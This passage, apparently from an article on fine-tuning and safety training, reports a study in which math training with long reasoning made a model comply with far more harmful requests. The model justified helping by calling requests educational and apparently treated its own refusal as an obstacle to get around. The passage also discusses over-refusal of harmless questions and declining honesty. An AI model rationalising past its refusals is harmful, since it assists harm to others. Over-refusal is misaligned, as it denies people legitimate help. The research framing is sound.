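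Ren and colleagues measured how training on mathematics affected refusals. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B-Base gave fully harmful replies to 20.0% of a set of 300 harmful requests. This rose to 53.7% after training on solutions with long reasoning, but only to 23.3% after training on the same final solutions with that reasoning removed. After training with the long reasoning, 67.3% of replies contained passages in which the model justified helping, for instance by calling the request educational, compared with 6.3% before training.

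Across checkpoints, the share of such passages rose and fell with the share of harmful replies, with a correlation of 0.98. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles, and treated its own refusal as another obstacle. This habit could spread under a fixed kernel if harmful requests and mathematics problems already shared the relevant features, or it could spread through new features. The comparison between the two training sets shows that the reasoning in the data was responsible, but it doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

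### What a developer can infer about continuing safety training

A safety behaviour that has not spread after one epoch may still spread with more training. The result of Ren and colleagues is a reason to continue for a few more epochs if the trained behaviour is still improving and the model is finishing its replies. If the behaviour is weak even on trained prompts, better examples or a more capable model are likely to help more than additional epochs.

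The card game suggests including test prompts on which the trained reply would be wrong, such as harmless questions that sound dangerous when the trained behaviour is refusal. If the model answers fewer of these correctly while refusing bomb requests as often as before, refusal is probably still spreading, and the developer may prefer an earlier checkpoint. The developer could also test honesty and instruction following, which declined in Jin and colleagues' models while the trained skill improved.

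Judging by the curves of emergent misalignment, effects on other prompts will probably keep growing after the trained behaviour appears complete. This could help safety training, since refusal of ransomware requests might keep rising after refusal of bomb requests has levelled off. But if the profile of effects across prompts is fixed, the extra steps will also raise refusal of harmless questions proportionally.

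If Zhang and colleagues' result carries over to safety training, changing the learning-rate schedule is unlikely to give a better balance. A more promising way to change which prompts the model refuses is to add examples of refusal from domains where it is wanted and answered prompts from domains where it isn't. The safe replies should also match ordinary replies in length and format. Otherwise the model may carry over a habit of writing longer answers to new topics, rather than the safe behaviour.
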